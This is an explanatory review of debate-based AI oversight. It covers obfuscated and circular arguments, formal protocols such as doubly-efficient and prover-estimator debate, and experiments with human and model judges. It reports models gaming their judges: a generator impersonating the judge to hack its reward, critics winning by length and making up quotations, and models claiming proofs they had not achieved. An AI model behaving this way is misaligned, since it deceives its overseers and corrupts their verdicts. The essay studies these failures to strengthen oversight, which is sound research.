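The 2020 rules let debaters give conditional probabilities. An honest debater can give A a 50% chance of being true, and "A implies F" a 0% chance of being true if A is true. These probabilities express exactly what the debater knows, but a dishonest critic can give the same ones for two steps of a sound argument.

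Recursion payments don't solve the problem either. If a debater defends an obfuscated argument with three levels and eight leaves, one of them false, whoever chooses the path has to guess, so the debate ends at a true leaf seven times out of eight. With the same illustrative scores as before (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a penalty of 0.1 per level), the debater's average score is 0.875 − 0.125 − 0.3 = 0.45, compared with 0 for staying silent.

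### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

An obfuscated argument is finite, has no loops and ends in leaves, so a judge with unlimited time could find the error by checking everything. But a judge with little time may be unable to tell it from a loop or an endless chain. Each step she examines looks sound, and the honest debater insists that something is wrong but can't locate it. Rewarding debaters for reaching a true leaf helps prevent loops and endless chains, but not obfuscated arguments, because they contain many true leaves.

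The judge could reject every long argument in which all the steps matter, but she would then reject many honest ones. Two of the honest physics arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. The largest disagreement at the leaves was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Thirty independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true, so a critic can reject the whole argument while only slightly doubting each claim.

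A reader suggested debating whether an argument has this suspicious character. That might help, but according to the reply, the reasons could be hard to defend in a debate. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than they can explain in steps a layperson could check.

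Amplification has a counterpart to this problem that doesn't require a dishonest debater. According to a reply in the comments on *Debate update*, it arises when someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. For example, a person might ask the model, for each of a thousand ranges, whether RSA-2048 has a factor in it. If the model answers no every time, it is right about nearly all the ranges, but the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. An overseer can't always distinguish this from a good decomposition without unpacking the whole tree.

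### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In complexity terms, it reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins.

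Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, develop a formal version of this approach. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater carries out an agreed procedure and writes down every step. Where the procedure calls for human judgment, the debater predicts what a human would say.
2. The opponent points to a step that it considers wrong.
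3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The procedure excludes studies with clear flaws and keeps only randomized trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks. People disagree about flaws, so the first debater predicts a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

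Obfuscation fails here because every step is simple enough for the opponent to check. If the procedure has T steps, an honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the human answers consistently, the number of questions they must answer stays constant however large T is. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

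When human answers vary, the proof assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so if K is close to the square root of T or larger, the proof no longer guarantees any savings.

The drawback is that the AI system has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up post about the paper, points out that a system may use shortcuts it learned in training, and that the version a human can check may be far longer. Suppose the system needs 1,000 steps and each step takes 1,000 more to explain. The full transcript has a million steps. If the opponent could ask for an explanation of just one step, the system would need to write only 2,000. But the opponent may not know which step to choose, in which case it has to check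 them all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one protocol that repeatedly halves a computation so that less of it has to be written out. The honest opponent can always tell which half is wrong, but only because it has enough computing power to run the whole computation itself.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers another way to keep the shortcut. In the dispute over RSA-2048, the opponent could secretly choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the first debater whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy claims to know but gets it wrong, the opponent has evidence that the first debater can't answer such questions.

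This depends on planting an answer without making the question look unusual, which isn't always possible. For example, a puzzle may ask for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a fixed output. These functions scramble data and are very hard to reverse, so nobody can easily make such a puzzle along with its solution. A commenter noted that the copy could also answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the first debater only if the questions were known to be similarly difficult, and that the researchers didn't know how to make the protocol work.

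### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. *Prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is designed for such arguments. One system, the prover, gives an answer and proposes subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, but doesn't have to know which one is false.

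A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and proposes subclaims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination. An agreed rule works out whether it makes the answer yes (1) or no (0).
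5. The protocol subtracts the estimator's earlier probability from this result. If the prover said "too low", it gains the difference. If it said "too high", it loses the difference. The estimator's score changes by the opposite amount.
6. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the next round starts from the estimator's probability for it.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and her verdict replaces the random draw.

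Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. To support this, it divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each is empty. For simplicity, assume that exactly one range contains a factor and that neither system knows which. The estimator runs a primality test and gives a 0% chance that the number has no factors. It also gives each range a 90% chance of being empty, which is consistent with the 0% figure because only one of the ten ranges contains a factor.

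The prover gains on average only if it finds a wrong probability and says whether it is too high or too low. If it picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The prover now gets no credit for a flaw that neither side can find.

### A stable argument and an unstable one

The estimator could abuse this freedom to cast doubt on a true argument by lowering the probability of each subclaim so slightly that the prover can hardly gain by objecting. Together, these small doubts could add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

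One example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when eight of twelve do. Removing the majority requires discrediting two of the eight. If the two are chosen at random, each supporting study has only a 1/4 chance of being discredited, but the conclusion always fails, which is four times as often, so ρ is 4.

Consider a short debate in which the prover truthfully says that most studies support the drug, and a human can check any one study. With ρ = 4, the protocol weights the scores by 1/4 in the first round and by 1 at the human check. The prover also gets an initial reward of 1/16 multiplied by the probability the estimator gives to its answer. The table shows the prover's average score if it always objects to the most inaccurate probability:

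| What the estimator does | Initial reward | First round | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate probabilities throughout | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Gives the answer 30%, then accurate probabilities for the studies | 0.019 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Gives the answer 30%, then lowers the probabilities for the studies to match | 0.019 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.194 |

In the last row, the estimator gives each supporting study a 17.5% chance of being flawed. If the doubt is spread evenly, this is the smallest chance that keeps its 30% estimate consistent. The prover picks one study, the human finds it sound, and the prover gains 0.175. The estimator loses the same amount whether it abandons the lie early or keeps it up, and it would have done better by telling the truth.

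Now suppose the prover has a true claim that depends on 100 steps, all of them necessary. The estimator again answers 30%, but to be consistent it now has to assign only a 0.7% chance of error to each step. The human check is then worth only 0.007 to the prover, whose total is about 0.026. The prover would get 0.063 from an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by being dishonest. This argument has ρ = 100. The protocol could use weights suited to that value, but the reward for a correct answer would then be tiny.

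### What the proof guarantees

If the prover has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful, where d is the number of levels. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so an honest prover can lose its reward if its argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover.

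Both results matter for training because the difference in reward has to be large enough to notice. Naive recursive debate with q subclaims at each of d levels may need about q^d debates before anyone catches a single flaw, while prover-estimator debate needs a number proportional to ρ^d. With q = 12, ρ = 4 and d = 5, q^d is 248,832 and ρ^d is 1,024.

The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator has to adapt to the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating it several times during training for each update to the prover. Their limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. They treat q as a small constant, but even a modest number of subclaims would make the limit useless in practice.

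More seriously, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a usable way to build it. The proof starts with a poor estimator and corrects its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can carry this out, because each correction requires the true answers, so training would still have to find the estimator.

The original preprint also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. A revision dated July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

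### Sampling the claims that matter

Li and colleagues (2026) handle the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. They measure how delicate an argument is by its *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ.

Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. For the twelve studies, overturning the conclusion takes at least two errors, so a weight of 1/2 on each of the eight supporting studies is enough, and the sensitivity is 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies support a drug, a single error can overturn the conclusion, so each of those 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

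The weights can also differ. Suppose the conclusion needs both a majority of the twelve studies and a clean safety audit. The audit gets a weight of 1 and the eight studies still get 1/2 each, for a total of 5.

In each round of the protocol:

1. The first debater proposes subclaims and says which are true. It loses if these answers don't support what it claimed in the previous round.
2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity. The first debater loses if it exceeds ρ.
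3. The opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues from there.

After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim. In the audit example, the opponent chooses the audit one time in five and each supporting study one time in ten. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims must have a total weight of at least 1, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/5.

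The opponent only has to know how the subclaims support the conclusion. It doesn't have to know which ones are false or even find them suspicious, so obfuscation doesn't help the first debater. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, and 3,067 separate debates give at least a 95% chance of catching the claim.

The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the opponent doesn't have to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

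But an opponent who *can* find the flaw can guide the debate to it along a single path, and random sampling gives up this great advantage. In the earlier tree of 20 levels, where every claim needs both of its subclaims, ρ is 2, so the protocol needs about a million debates.

### What "optimal" means here

Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*. Their lower bound applies to each argument tree separately, whereas many lower bounds show only that some problem in a class is hard. If every step in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method of checking that tree needs a number of judgments that grows at least as fast as ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgments.

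The lower bound is consistent with the result that doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number of human judgments, because the bound also counts the judgments that the honest opponent predicts for itself. In doubly-efficient debate, the human might answer only one question, but the opponent has worked through the entire argument beforehand.

The lower bound holds only if the only way to learn how a human would judge a leaf is to ask. Classical proof methods do better by using the internal structure of a computation, but doing the same here would require something like the source code of human judgment. Li and colleagues think this is implausible, although they leave open whether some other assumption could help. They also wonder whether a protocol could use the first debater's limits, since that debater can't locate the error either.

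### Where loops and endless chains go

None of these protocols includes a check for loops. Prover-estimator debate, like the protocol of Li and colleagues, fixes the number of levels in advance, so a debater whose argument loops or goes on forever runs out of levels and has to show the human a claim. This is the same rank rule, with the level as the rank.

The proofs assume that the human can judge the last claim correctly. If she can't, the protocols offer no protection, since the steps of a loop can satisfy all the protocols' other conditions. A debater also can't use a sound argument with more than d levels without finding a shallower version.

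Doubly-efficient debate avoids endless chains because the agreed procedure finishes in T steps, but it can still allow loops. In one version, the first debater also supplies a plan and a step-by-step justification, and the procedure checks that each step is clearly correct. A circular justification could pass this check. The protocol guarantees only the verdict that the full procedure would give, so the procedure itself has to rule out loops, for example by requiring each step to cite only earlier ones.

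### Which true claims are left out?

Mathematical theorems are the clearest case of true claims without stable arguments, because one false step can ruin a proof. A second, independent proof wouldn't help. If each proof has 50 necessary steps, an estimator can spread probability over pairs of errors, one in each proof, and ρ is still 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for claims based on noisy evidence.

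Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments, like those in empirical science, to be stable because both combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems too optimistic for some legal questions. Their 2023 paper opens with examples of misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An argument about what a contract means may depend entirely on one comma.

Software has a similar problem. The proposed remedy is for the prover to supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. The tests give good evidence that the code usually works, but much weaker evidence that it never fails on rare inputs.

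Defenders of stability reply that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise human judgments being exactly right. This is a reasonable rule for judges, but it is less satisfying when a debater knows that every step is true and has no other way to show it. The protocol then rejects a correct answer, even though both debaters may know it is correct.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

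Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. He suggested that she might have always thought obfuscation threatened only *completeness*, the ability to accept true claims. Or she might doubt the protocol's *soundness*, its ability to reject false claims, because a good estimator might be too hard to find in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. She said a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

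Her point about completeness seems right, but it depends on whether the judge trusts arguments by default. A judge who trusts every argument until someone finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments for false claims, while one who distrusts them all will also reject the honest physics arguments. The later protocols improve on blanket distrust by letting the judge accept long arguments that are stable. The honest physics trees don't appear to qualify, because an error in any of their many claims could undermine the whole argument.

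The safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs a protocol without obfuscated arguments and relies on the stability assumption to get one. Pfau proposed a way to assess how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge couldn't see, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

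## What do experiments with people and models show?

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a circular argument in a debate, in amplification or in market making and measures how often the overseer accepts it. It also seems that no one has split real questions to several depths and compared the error rates. The nearest evidence comes from studies of model-written proofs, people judging debates, and models trained to win debates.

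### Models that assume what they have to prove

Experts grading language models' proofs have found circular ones. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. Seven evaluators, each with a national olympiad medal or doctoral training in a relevant field, graded the solutions and labeled the fallacies in those that failed. One of the six labels was begging the question, or assuming the conclusion.

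Even the best model solved only 3.8% of the problems, but circularity wasn't the main reason for the failures. In four of the five models, the most frequent fallacy was inventing false facts, and proposing a method without justifying it was also common. Begging the question was more common in geometry, where more of the problems depend on logical statements than on algebra.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how to grade university-level proofs, describes a pattern it calls "verbose circularity". On a problem about Eulerian numbers, models wrote pages of dense algebra, got stuck, and then stated the conclusion as an established fact. An expert gave o3-deep-research zero because it "eventually just assumes what is to be proved". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.25 for some correct calculations, but its proof ended by asserting the claim in slightly different words. A search for repeated text could miss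 this restatement. The expert who caught it could read the whole proof, which a judge in decomposed oversight can't do.

The models in these studies weren't trying to deceive anyone, but they rarely admitted failure. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded attempts at that year's USA Math Olympiad, human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, while the models almost always claimed success. In two attempts, however, o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Debate rules that depend on a player conceding when it has nothing left to say would require training models to admit failure.

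The best source for counts of loops is a set of proofs that a program can check. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs in a very simple formal notation. They found cycles in 64 of 154 proofs (42%) by Mistral's Magistral, 16 of 138 (12%) by Claude Opus 4.1, and 1 of 114 (just under 1%) by GPT-5.

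These cycles are repeated steps. If every line has to follow from earlier lines, repeating one wastes space but can't make a false conclusion look proved. The counts are therefore better evidence of how well a model keeps track of the steps it has already taken than of how often it would fool a judge.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step and then reject the same step when given it alone. This finding supports checking arguments piece by piece, but such checks don't help with a circular argument whose steps are all valid.

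### Do model judges notice a loop?

The closest thing to a planted-loop test is *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for *process-level reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. To build it, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to mathematics problems so that they contained particular flaws. Of the 6,216 items, 758 test for circular logic. These solutions average about ten steps, and the first flawed step comes at about the fifth.

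On a scale where random guessing scores 50, people scored 81.7 on the circular items and the best model, an early version of Gemini 2.0 with extended reasoning, scored 63.8. The specialized reward models averaged 52.9, partly because some of them approve almost every step. Across all kinds of flaw, two of these models correctly judged about 95% of the sound steps but only 17% of the flawed ones.

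Missing one of these loops does little harm, though. Song and colleagues treat circular logic as a form of redundancy, in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step and the detour can be deleted to leave a correct solution. But in the loop where 8 − 5 is 2 because 2 + 5 is 8, deleting the circular part would leave no argument. The benchmark tests whether a judge detects repetition, and a model could do well at that without checking what supports a conclusion.

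The scores are also from early 2025, and model judges have improved since. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed models a correct solution and a fallacious one, and told them that exactly one was right, the models picked the correct one 46% to 57% of the time. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports much better results on the Open Proof Corpus, which contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% of proofs correctly, compared with 90.4% for a human. The two tests used different proofs, so the gap in scores isn't purely a measure of progress.

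Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. In debate and market making, one model may play several roles, so a copy that overlooked a loop when writing an argument may overlook it again when attacking that argument.

A judge can also make too much of a loop. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives an example of three statements whose truth depends on one another:

- A is true exactly when B is true.
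- B is true exactly when C is false.
- C is true exactly when B is true and A is false.

Following the references never settles anything, because A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on both A and B. Trying all eight combinations of true and false shows that only one is consistent, with A and B true and C false, so the loop has a single fixed point.

Bae gave four open models 56 such systems, along with versions that broke the loop by replacing the references that closed it with the correct values. The models could answer that the queried statement was true, false or undetermined, or that the system was inconsistent. "Inconsistent" was always wrong, but the models chose it 31 percentage points more often for the circular versions than for the versions without a loop.

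A judge with this habit would count a circular argument as evidence against its conclusion, instead of giving it no weight. But Bae's models were solving puzzles, not judging how well an argument supports its conclusion. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

### What human judges got wrong

The 2020 trials with people produced obfuscated arguments but no count of how often these arguments worked. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) counted verdicts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They asked hard questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine.

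The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a judge questioned a single expert who had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges chose correctly in 74% of 96 of these sessions. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Michael and colleagues then labeled the causes of the wrong verdicts. One debate could have several:

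| What went wrong | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% |
| The judge stopped right after changing her mind | 8% |
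| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% |

With 154 debates and 84% accuracy, only about 25 verdicts were wrong, so the last row probably represents a single debate. Overlong or tangled arguments rarely appear in the table. But the debates averaged 2.7 rounds, and a verbatim excerpt counts as a leaf, so most arguments were probably only a step or two from something the judge could check. The study tests the judge and the debaters but provides almost no evidence about the effects of argument depth.

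Its scoring does bear on who should be penalized for long debates. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she continued the debate. Debaters had no length penalty, because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing badly. Recursion payments instead penalize the debaters for length.

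The judge's penalty for each extra round was small. Moving from 50% to 60% confidence in the right answer raised her score by about 0.26, enough to offset the penalty for five more rounds. So when judges stopped too soon, overconfidence is a more likely reason than the penalty. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

That makes it harder to dismiss the researchers' worry that, on some questions, the best play by both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and the debate would end in a stalemate. They hoped the judge would at least report her uncertainty instead of confidently believing the wrong answer, but an overconfident judge might not do so.

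Michael and colleagues also couldn't rule out that dishonest debaters had a winning strategy but failed to find it. Finding one, if it exists, would take much stronger pressure to win than a university debating team provides, and they suggested that the search might have to wait for capable AI debaters.

In the same study, judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Kenton and others got more mixed results that year in tests where debaters didn't have that advantage. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate between models with no special training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

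### Training models to win

Kenton and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Shah and Brown-Cohen, applied stronger pressure by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as generator and argued as critic that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favored the generator, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The comparison version had no critic.

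Without a critic, the generator learned to cheat by impersonating the judge or a critic in its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge accepted unjustified claims, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop.

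These results depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The preliminary runs are the clearest experimental sign so far that length alone can win a debate, although the critiques were long prose, not long chains of valid steps. Length also helped the side attacking the answer, whereas most of the theoretical worry is about the side defending one.

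The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew as the text ran further over the limit. All three limits kept the game balanced, but at 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The researchers acknowledge that a limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation could have helped the judge.

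A short word limit would still let critics point out some of the flaws discussed here. In a numbered argument, "Step 31 depends on step 40" is enough to expose a bad link. But a critic could easily need more than 150 words to show that two differently worded claims are really the same, or that a term has changed its meaning during the argument. So the limit that stops critics from winning by length may also keep them from showing that a well-paraphrased argument is circular.

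Several smaller experiments in the study bear on proposals from earlier sections:

- **More rounds.** When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, letting the generator answer the critique helped. Accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. But the critic bluffed and made up quotations, and the generator replied with capital letters and accusations.
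- **Draws.** Preliminary debates that allowed a draw did about as well as training with no critic, or worse. This is a warning for rules that leave a question undecided when nobody can defend an answer, although these debates had no deeper levels for anyone to pay for.
- **Numbered steps.** Having the generator write its solution as short numbered steps, with no critic, lowered its peak accuracy, which then fell quickly. A numbered list may need an opponent to search it before it does any good.
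- **Convincing the judge.** A critic that trained on the true answers became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

Here the critic could often tell that a solution was wrong, but the judge was still hard to persuade. This slow progress at persuasion is a problem for any scheme that relies on an opponent to expose a loop, because proofs about debate usually assume that pointing out a flaw settles the matter.

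The study tests training directly, so it is stronger evidence than experiments that only prompt models to argue. It can't show how debate handles unsupported chains of argument, because the judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning. Under these rules, a circular solution with the right answer was supposed to beat a critic who exposed the loop. The debates also couldn't go deeper, since each consisted of a solution, a critique and at most one reply.

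Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a worse result. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model had nearly mastered its problems before training. Neither experiment shows which outcome is more typical.

### Stacking one overseer on another

If a judge can oversee only a slightly stronger system, one remedy is to use several levels. A trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using four games, including debate. The levels are models of increasing ability, not claims and subclaims, so the number of levels is different from the length of an argument.

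Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In debate, two models argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third judged. The questions came from four datasets, with 20 from each.

On three of the datasets, generally more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. On the fourth, neither skill changed much with capability. Engels and colleagues call the pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge can avoid being misled by very persuasive debaters. But they only prompted the debaters, and training can teach a model new ways to win, as it did for the critic that learned to win by writing at length. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system trained to find arguments the judge can't check.

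To estimate the effect of stacking, Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each level, because every level has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If a point of general ability is worth a point in the game for both sides, their formula gives:

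| Levels of oversight | Chance of success at each level | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Breaking a claim down through more levels makes each step easier, but each added level is another chance to fail, so the benefit peaks and then declines. Long arguments are risky for the same reason, even when each step is probably right.

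Based on the measured ratings, the estimated chance of success against a system 400 points more capable was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's rate is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half of all single debates.

Engels and colleagues tested only single levels of oversight and calculated the results for stacks of several levels. They note that mistakes in a real stack might depend on one another, and so compound or weaken. Circular arguments could make them compound. If the first overseer accepts a circular argument and its verdict trains the next overseer, that model may learn to accept the same argument. The levels above it would then share a blind spot, which multiplying separate probabilities for each level doesn't account for.
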